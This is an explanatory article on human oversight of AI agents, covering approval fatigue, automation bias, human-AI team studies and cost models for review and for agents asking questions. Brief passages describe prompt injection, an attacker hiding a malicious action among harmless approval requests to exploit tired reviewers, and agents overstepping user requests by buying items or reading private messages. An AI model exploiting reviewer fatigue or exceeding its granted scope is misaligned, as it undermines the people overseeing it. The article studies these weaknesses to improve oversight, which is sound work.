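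Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant approvals do not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode defeats prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Both safeguards in the experiment are imperfect, although one is worse, and a system that relies on either still needs limits on what the agent can access.

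### Repetition and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as approval requests repeat. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with it, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who had passed 50 prompts when the command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect a need to get on with the job rather than growing trust in the agent.

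The problem predates LLM agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites security research from the early 2010s that found few people read the permissions an app requested on installation, and that people accepted consent dialogs more readily when they looked like familiar boilerplate. The same research found that a warning's design greatly affected whether it worked.

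Even an alert reviewer can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt might ask for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, without showing the dangerous code inside it. Showing fewer prompts helps with the problem of automatic approval, but only more informative prompts help reviewers catch hidden dangers.

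If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found this in a simulation with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to classify. A guard program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly until the number of reviews reaches a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to 20% after 65.

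Under these assumptions, sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent. An attacker could also exploit the decline by burying one malicious action under harmless requests. With 50 harmless requests, this worked 40% of the time against a guard that escalated most routine actions.

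Turan states that the shape of this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. Fatigue can explain the later drop to 5%, but most of the misses must have another cause.

People may also respond to repetition by changing how they oversee the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. In the terms used earlier, they moved from approval to supervision. If those users are watching the work in some other way, a falling rate of careful approvals overstates the loss of oversight, though an action that takes a fraction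 of a second is hard to interrupt.

### Rare errors

The dangerous command came only once per session, which makes it hard to catch even for a reviewer who isn't tired. In visual search experiments, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a target. A reviewer who has just approved 40 safe commands has good reason to expect the next one to be safe too.

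This complicates the formula, because d and φ then depend on p. As the agent's errors become rarer, the reviewer becomes less likely to notice them but also less likely to raise false alarms. Suppose the reviewer of the 95% agent catches only 20% of the errors and wrongly flags only 1% of the correct results, with r and h as before. Accuracy after review is then 95.3%, a slight benefit instead of the slight harm shown in the table. In both cases, the reviewer changes accuracy very little.

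People caught a far larger share of bad actions when those actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these oversteps, but also denied about 6% of the actions the task required.

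This catch rate and false alarm rate come from the same people, so they can go into the formula. If blocking an unwanted action fully repairs the error and denying a required one fully spoils the result (r = h = 1), review breaks even when the agent gets 0.596/(0.596 + 0.059), or 91%, of actions right. Reviewers like these would raise the share of correctly handled actions only for an agent below that accuracy. If the agent can ask again after a mistaken denial, h is smaller and the break-even accuracy is higher.

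The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% to how often bad actions came up. In Yan's study, the prompts described each action in plain language, the sessions lasted about 11 minutes, and participants had just considered examples of the same kinds of action. The study also had a second group, in which a model handled eight safe actions by itself and sent ten to the person, seven of them unwanted. Unwanted actions made up 70% of this group's prompts, against 39% in the first group, yet people blocked a slightly smaller share of them (53.9%). This counts against the simple idea that people block a larger share of bad actions when those actions are more frequent, and further increases may matter little once bad actions are already common.

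Fewer prompts did not guarantee better review either. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, since Yan recruited some of the third group later, and its members saw only the actions they had to review under their own rules. Some of the unwanted actions were also harmless enough that a user might welcome them, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved.

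### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can lead to what *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes as commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system has raised no alarm. Omission errors are a particular risk when an agent asks for approval only occasionally, because the user may assume that all is well whenever it doesn't ask.

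*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

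The radiologists had the skill to read these images, but seeing an answer first seems to have led them to rely on it instead of their own judgement. Fatigue and the rarity of errors do not explain this well, because 50 images is a short session and almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. The effect was much smaller among more experienced radiologists, but it did not disappear. The study used a simulated product with an unusually high error rate, so the size of the drop may be different in a hospital.

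Reviewers may accept an incorrect recommendation even when they distrust it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a pilot study of mostly nurses. On average, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Reviewers may find a doubtful recommendation plausible enough to accept, or accept it because checking takes more effort.

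Some experts trust AI too little. The same study cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, even though they could tell good advice from bad. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), 227 radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also didn't account for the overlap between the two, in effect counting the same evidence twice. In the formula, too much trust lowers d and too little raises φ, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical will tend to improve d but worsen φ.

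### Following the agent on judgement calls

Some decisions in an agent's work have no single right answer, and these are where the person's judgement is supposed to matter most. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether it does. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of estimating cause and effect, analysed data with a coding agent and recommended whether to expand or discontinue a programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

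The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. The agent's assigned view on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments from the agent, but only 15% mentioned it.

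KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German trade press, helps to explain this. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken any position. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Of those who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed.

Both options in this study were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and a busy analyst could reasonably accept the first sound suggestion. The agent was also instructed to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent, and the participants were new to the subject, agricultural advice. But the result undermines the idea that a human sign-off adds an independent opinion. KIberblick reports that an agent with no instructions to take a side chose the same set of options in 91% of test runs. If 50 analysts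 each deferred to that agent, most would produce the same analysis.

### Who has to be better for the pair to gain

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together. This meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses them as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

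Overall, pairs of human and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Pairs did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the split. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
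|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, for example, has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments therefore resemble a person reviewing an agent, though most involved a single prediction rather than a long run of actions.

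Most of the AI in that analysis was older than today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect either way among its studies from 2022–23. But the loss persists with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier studies. Pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35).

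The second figure comes from the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data for this meta-analysis. Human researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different developer found no wrong averages or sample sizes in another 30. The comparison is slightly unfavourable to pairs, because picking the better of two measured scores afterwards tends to favour a score that was high partly by chance.

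People can gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%.

The experiments may underestimate what practised reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. Without such feedback, people cannot learn when the AI is reliable. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) than in those without it (g = −0.17), but the evidence is tentative and none of the studies varied feedback on purpose. Someone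 approving an agent's commands usually lacks this feedback too, since a wrongly approved command may cause no visible trouble for weeks.

"Better" also has to mean better at a particular part of the work. The gains in HAS-Bench came from tasks where the person held information the agent lacked, whereas in most of these experiments the person and the AI judged the same case from much the same evidence. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation across studies. For radiology, Agarwal and colleagues similarly concluded that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using the AI's predictions, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

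## How much human involvement is worth its cost?

Human input can raise accuracy and still cost more than it saves. If a reviewer spends an hour preventing a ten-dollar mistake, the result improves, but the reviewer's time probably costs more than the mistake would have. Deciding how much involvement to pay for requires measuring accuracy, human time and the damage from errors in the same unit.

### A utility model

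Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, offer a simple way of doing this. They argue that developers should build agents that work with people before they aim for full autonomy, and they define the utility of an agent system as

U = V·S − C_h − C_e.

V is the value of a successful task and S is the success rate, between 0 and 1. C_h is the human cost, which covers the time people spend answering, correcting and approving. C_e is the cost of errors, including lost money, damaged reputation and harm to society. More human involvement, h, usually raises S and lowers C_e, but it also raises C_h. The best level, h*, maximizes U.

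Suppose a person spends one more minute on the task. Utility rises by V times the increase in the success rate, rises again by the fall in error costs, and drops by the price of the minute. The extra minute is worth paying for as long as the two gains together exceed the price. At the best level they are equal:

V·S′(h) − C_e′(h) = C_h′(h).

The prime marks the change per extra minute. C_e′ is normally negative, so subtracting it adds to the benefit.

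For example, suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks when it works alone, and every ten minutes of human attention halves the failure rate. Attention costs $1 a minute, and a failure is $200 worse than a success, counting both the lost value and the damage. The first minute saves about $2.70. The saving per minute falls to $1 after about 15 minutes, so 15 minutes is about the best amount of attention. The agent still fails about 7% of its tasks at that point, but preventing more failures would cost more than it saves.

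This calculation relies on returns diminishing from the first minute. In many jobs the first few minutes achieve nothing, because the reviewer has to read the whole document before noticing any errors, so spending no time and spending 20 minutes may both be better than spending five. Other choices are all or nothing, such as whether to include an approval step. In both situations it is safer to calculate U for each realistic option and compare the totals.

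Zou and colleagues count response time as part of the value of the result, V, instead of giving delay its own term in the equation, so V should fall as h rises if waiting matters. For example, a fraud alert held for an hour awaiting approval may be worthless. To limit delay, they propose that agents do most subtasks alone and involve people only at critical decisions.

Workload is harder to include because the equation treats each task separately, while one reviewer may handle hundreds. In Turan's simulation of approval fatigue, reviews beyond the person's capacity made all later reviews less reliable. Another review can then cause the tired reviewer to miss errors in other tasks, and the current task's C_h doesn't include those errors.

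Human input can also lower S, as it did when reviewers spoiled correct results. Zou and colleagues accept that poor feedback may temporarily reduce the success rate, but argue that an agent with no feedback would keep repeating its own biases and make more errors. This is a good reason to give an agent some feedback, but not to give it feedback on every task.

Zou and colleagues don't estimate any of the terms, and they note that researchers rarely measure the burden on the people involved. The equation favors human participation when error costs are large and automation when they are small, so without estimates it can't settle their claim that today's agents still need a lot of human participation.

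### Do better agents need less human time?

Zou and colleagues expect h* to fall as AI improves, and in the example it does if nothing else changes. If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the first minute of attention saves about 70 cents but costs a dollar, so the best level of involvement is zero.

But people tend to give better agents bigger jobs. A company whose agent reliably drafts refund emails may let it issue refunds, and later let it decide who qualifies. The table continues the example with different failure rates and stakes.

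| Failure rate without a person | Cost of a failure | Best amount of human time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | 15 minutes |
| 5% | $200 | none |
| 5% | $2,000 | 28 minutes |
| 1% | $2,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1% | $20,000 | 38 minutes |

The best amount of human time, h*, depends on the failure rate multiplied by the loss from each failure. An agent that fails a quarter as often but handles tasks with ten times as much at stake should get more supervision. Involvement should shrink only if failure rates fall faster than stakes rise, which the prediction of a falling h* assumes.

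The table probably overestimates how much people can improve a strong agent. It is based on the assumption that ten minutes of human attention halves the failures of strong and weak agents alike, but in the studies of human–AI pairs, people added little when the AI was better than they were. High stakes justify paying for review only if the reviewer can find the errors.

### When one review pays

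The same reasoning gives a rule for a single check of an agent's finished work. As before, p is the agent's accuracy and d is the reviewer's catch rate. Let c be the cost of a review, f the cost of repairing an error, and L the cost of an error that nobody catches. Without review, the expected cost of errors is (1 − p)·L per task. With review, every task costs c, each caught error costs f and each missed error still costs L, for a total of

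c + (1 − p)·[d·f + (1 − d)·L].

Subtracting one from the other shows that review pays when

(1 − p)·d·(L − f) > c.

This version assumes that the reviewer repairs every error they catch and raises no false alarms.

Suppose an uncaught error costs $200, a repair costs $30, a review costs $10, and the reviewer catches half the errors. Each caught error saves $200 − $30 = $170, so a review saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $170 = $17 if the agent is 80% accurate, but only $4.25 if it is 95% accurate. The review is worth its $10 cost if the agent's error rate is above 10/(0.5 × 170), or 11.8%.

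The result depends heavily on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing the 80%-accurate agent's work saves $4.62, less than the $10 it costs, and the break-even error rate rises to 43%. The 13.6% is only illustrative, because the testers were clicking through prompts and someone who spends $10 worth of time on a result would probably catch more.

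Solving the rule for L shows how expensive an uncaught error has to be before a $10 review is worthwhile.

| Agent's accuracy | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $130 | $398 |
| 95% | $430 | $1,501 |
| 99% | $2,030 | $7,383 |

Even with a 99% accurate agent, a $5,000 payment is worth checking if the reviewer catches half the errors, but checking it the way the testers checked commands would waste money.

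False alarms make review less worthwhile. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the correct results from the agent that is 80% accurate. Suppose also that each unnecessary repair costs $30 and that half of them spoil the result, which costs another $200. False alarms then add an average of $5.20 to the cost of each task, and the net benefit of review falls from $7 to $1.80. The earlier formula for accuracy after review measures the same damage as lost accuracy rather than in dollars.

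A company can also choose how careful the review should be. Suppose a $25 review would catch 90% of errors, compared with 50% for the $10 review. The extra $15 would catch another 40% of all errors, saving an average of 0.4 × $170 = $68 for each error the agent makes. The $25 review is therefore better only if the agent is wrong more than 22% of the time. Between 12% and 22%, the $10 review is best.

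The cost of an uncaught error is usually the hardest number to estimate because it is an average that a few disasters can dominate. If 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $20,000, the average is $299, and two-thirds of that comes from the one disaster. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch cheap and expensive errors equally often. A reviewer who reliably fixes typos but misses a wrong account number will have a respectable catch rate but save very little money.

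### Sending only the risky cases to a person

An agent with an average error rate of 5% may almost never get some tasks wrong but often get others wrong. The rule also works for individual tasks, with the estimated chance of error on that task in place of 1 − p. In the example, a task should go to the reviewer if its chance of error is above 11.8%.

In 1970, C. K. Chow published a similar rule for pattern recognition, the reject rule, which leaves an input unclassified when the chance of error exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of leaving the input unclassified. If a reviewer catches every error and repairs are free, the rule above reduces to the same form, and a task goes to a person when its chance of error exceeds c/L.

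Reviewing only risky tasks can be worthwhile even when an agent is so accurate that reviewing every task costs more than it saves. Suppose the 95% agent completes 1,000 tasks and makes 50 errors, and its confidence scores flag 100 tasks that contain 35 of those errors. Reviewing all 1,000 tasks costs $10,000 and saves $4,250, while reviewing the 100 flagged tasks costs $1,000 and saves $2,975. If the scores didn't predict errors, the flagged tasks would contain about five errors, and reviewing them would save only $425.

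How much human involvement is worthwhile therefore depends on how well the scores separate good work from bad. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better at this than older ones on airline tasks, but not on general-assistant tasks.

In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, Tavakoli and Zamani (2025) tested selective review on the labelling of 1,034 clarification panes, the multiple-choice questions that a search engine shows when a query is ambiguous. Four language models rated each pane on a five-point scale and stated how confident they were. The workflow accepted the models' majority rating if their average confidence was high and their confidence scores were close together. Otherwise it used a human rating. The researchers set the thresholds on a 10% sample to minimise human effort while keeping agreement with human raters acceptably high.

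Human effort fell by 45% for rating how much people would prefer each pane, and by 24% to 30% for four other judgements, such as overall quality and how well the options covered the query. Agreement was far higher than for any model alone. On preferences, weighted kappa was 0.76, compared with 0.33 for the best single model, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

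Most of that agreement came from the design of the test. For every item that the workflow sent to a person, Tavakoli and Zamani filled in the existing human label, then scored the results against those same labels, so the reviewed items were correct by definition. In their published counts for the preference task, 239 of the 1,034 final ratings differ from the human label. All of these must be among the roughly 465 ratings that the workflow accepted without review, so about half of the accepted ratings were wrong. Most missed by only one point, which may be good enough for some purposes, but the 45% saving came with a large drop in quality on the unreviewed items.

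### Choosing what to ask the reviewer

Handing a task to a person achieves little if the person finds it as hard as the agent does. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) look for the places where a human adds something the AI's assessment lacks. Earlier methods, known as learning to defer, hand whole cases to a person, whereas Tan and colleagues divide each case into factors and ask the person about only a few.

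Their test case is the review of scientific papers. A language model scores a paper on ten aspects, such as clarity, novelty and the strength of its evidence, and a human reviewer judges a limited number. In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking about aspect j is

β_j² · Var(H_j⊥).

H_j⊥ is the part of the human judgement on aspect j that the AI's scores can't predict, and its variance measures how much we can learn by asking a person. β_j measures how strongly that part affects the paper's overall score. An aspect is worth a person's time only if both the variance and β_j are large.

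A large gap between the AI's scores and a person's isn't enough reason to ask for human input. If a model scores every paper two points too high, subtracting two points corrects it, and a human score would add nothing. A person has a lot to add when the model gives nearly every paper the same score but human scores vary widely.

Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021, and tried to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave each paper. When asked directly for a score, GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 1.87 points, and it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 rejected papers. A statistical model trained on GPT-5-mini's scores for ten aspects of each paper was off by about 0.70. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgements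 on all ten. With two other language models, the error using human judgements on three aspects was within 0.013 points of the error using all ten.

The three aspects were the same for every paper: the strength of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance. A conference could therefore use a fixed list instead of a system that chooses aspects for each paper. Other plausible rules did worse. With two aspects, for example, choosing those where the AI and the human were likely to disagree most gave predictions that were 0.08 to 0.14 points less accurate.

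Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers for them. The scores in those same reviews set the target, which makes prediction easier than it would be in practice. To check this, they took the judgements from one review and predicted the average score of the others. Human judgements on three aspects then closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and combining them with all ten human judgements, slightly less than the 94% to 98% in the original test.

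They do not claim to save reviewers time, because a reviewer has to read the paper whether the form asks about three aspects or ten. Selecting whole cases for human review avoids this problem, because a person never opens the cases that the agent handles.

Another weakness of the rule is that it never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and a judgement that rarely varies looks uninformative. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such factors to a person and having people fully review a random sample of papers. Any scheme that checks only suspicious cases needs a similar sample to catch the types of error that the agent makes with confidence.

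### What trying, checking and redoing cost

The prices in the examples above are invented. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides measured ones for professional work, from OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks in 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks in the main comparison, a professional took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at typical wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86, about a quarter as much.

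Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes time M, review takes R, doing the task by hand takes H, and the model's work is good enough with probability w, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)·H.

The models took only minutes, so trying a model saves time when w is above about R/H, or 27%, and saves money when w is above about 24%. The table shows speed and cost relative to a professional working without AI. Numbers above 1 are improvements.

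| Model | Work beats the professional's | Speed, one try | Cost saving, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost saving, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professionals, but checking and redoing that work reduced the speedup to 1.12 times. With GPT-4o, the professional would have been better off working without the model. Even a model that always succeeded would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes on review. As models improve, review takes up a growing share of the total time, and the pressure to skip it grows too.

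The columns for repeated tries assume that each attempt has the same chance of success. Tasks vary in difficulty, so a model that has just failed one is more likely to fail it again, and the real gains are probably smaller. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would also improve the instructions after each failure and review the next attempt faster, which would increase the gains.

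Other choices make the models look worse than they were. The formula counts work that equals the professional's as a failure, and it assumes that the professional then redoes the task from scratch. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", so many of those results probably needed an hour of editing rather than a day of new work.

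But the calculation also assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and it leaves out some costs. One is the cost of writing the complete instructions that came with the tasks. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers gave it shorter ones. Another is the cost of a catastrophic error. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing results (less than 2% of all its results) to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. If these were the only errors worth catching and a reviewer caught half of them, an $86 review would pay for itself once a catastrophe cost roughly $10,000, which isn't a high figure for a medical or legal task.

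These success rates are for models from 2025 or earlier. Current models would do better, but their work still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Developer time with AI

GDPval's savings come from a formula, whereas METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed people doing real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

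The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. People who misjudge their own time this badly can't be relied on to estimate C_h, so a company that asks its staff how much time an agent saves may conclude that it saves time when it actually adds time.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first one. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to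 either group's speed.

The true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. These were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Task times had become difficult to measure too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR (2026) concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much.

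METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Zou and colleagues' argument relies on this kind of fall in C_h, here a reduction of almost half in the human time needed for the same result. However, the pilot tested only one task, and nobody in it worked without AI.

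Workers report bigger gains. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the developers in the first trial.

### When reviewers become the bottleneck

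When an agent saves its user time, it may add work for the person checking the result. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software development at 718 companies, comparing those that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the companies' output of finished software didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer, more of the code needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

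The break-even rule treats the cost of a review as fixed, but these results suggest that it rises as agents produce more work. If reviewers have no spare time, their hourly wage understates the cost, because each review displaces another. Suppose a team can check 100 results a week, and more than 100 have at least a 30% chance of error. With the earlier prices, a review saves $25.50 on a result with a 30% chance of error and $17 on one with a 20% chance. The second review would be worth its $10 cost, but not if it displaced the first. The team should then raise its threshold from 11.8% to at least 30%, or hire another reviewer, who would pay for themselves as long as results above 11.8% were still going unchecked.

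## When should an agent stop and ask?

A question asked before the agent acts can prevent an error that a reviewer would otherwise have to find afterwards. But it takes up someone's attention, and the agent may have to wait for the reply. Asking makes sense when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption and the wait.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent is about to rebook a flight and is 90% sure that the customer wants economy. Correcting a booking in the wrong cabin would cost $100. If the agent books economy now, its expected loss is 10% of $100, or $10. A reliable answer from the customer would remove that loss, so the agent should ask if the interruption and delay cost less than $10. If the agent were 99% sure, the answer would be worth only $1. Asking has no value if the answer couldn't change the booking, however uncertain the agent is.

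Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a general rule. The agent's belief, b, is the set of probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want. V(b) is the expected value of the best action available on that belief. Each possible answer y to a question q would change the belief to b_y, so the value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y)·V(b_y) − V(b),

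where p(y) is the probability of each answer. The agent subtracts the cost of asking, puts the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

A simpler approach is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on 20 Questions, where identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, but their agent kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

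With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the value rule scored 5.01. The best alternative, which the researchers had tuned for that penalty, scored 3.65. The rule did worse when the penalty was larger. At 0.10 points per question, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0.

An agent with accurate probabilities would gain on average from every question it chose to ask, so it should not do worse than an agent that never asks. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

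### Search, ask or carry on with other work

An agent can sometimes find missing information without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search existing records, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. Earlier orders may contain the answer, and the agent could work out the full cost of each supplier's offer without it.

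The model divides time into periods. One search or one unit of other work takes a period, so the agent can't do both at once. The records contain the answer with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

This chance falls with every failure, because each one makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer at all.

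The agent can keep searching while a question waits for the person, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds first. There are four costs: w for each period the task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for interrupting the person, and η for the person's time answering. The person is available in any period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods.

Suppose the question is waiting, the person is busy and the agent has no other work. Another search is then worthwhile if

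q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the chance of success multiplied by what success would save, which is the person's time and the expected wait. The interruption cost κ doesn't appear because the agent has already incurred it.

Wang and colleagues give an example with w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. A successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3.

| Failed searches so far | Chance the next succeeds | Expected saving | Search again for 0.1? |
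|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | 21.4% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 13.6% | 0.41 | Yes |
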